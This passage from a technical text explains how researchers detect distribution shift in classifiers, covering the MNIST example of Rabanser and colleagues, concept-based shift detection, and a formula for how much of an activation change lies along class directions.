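A sensitive test also detects changes that don't matter. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between the training and test images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. One difference was that the sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, which did not harm the classifier. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, they needed the digit classes again. They labelled the images that the old-or-new classifier most confidently classified as new, then measured the original classifier's accuracy on them.

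*Failing Conceptually* (2021) uses classes earlier, in the detection step itself. It detects shifts through concepts that people can understand and ranks the concepts by how much each one changed. In its experiments, this worked at least as well as the soft and hard methods. It can explain a shift only in terms of concepts that someone chose beforehand.

A researcher can measure how much of a movement in activations the chosen classes cover. If Δ is the change in the average activation and P projects onto the space spanned by the differences between class averages, the share covered is ‖PΔ‖² / ‖Δ‖². A small share means that most of the movement lies outside that space, but the part inside it may still be the important one. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on safety data, movement along their probe's direction made up only 0.17% of ‖Δ‖², yet it was enough to cause the surge in false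 alarms described in the previous section.
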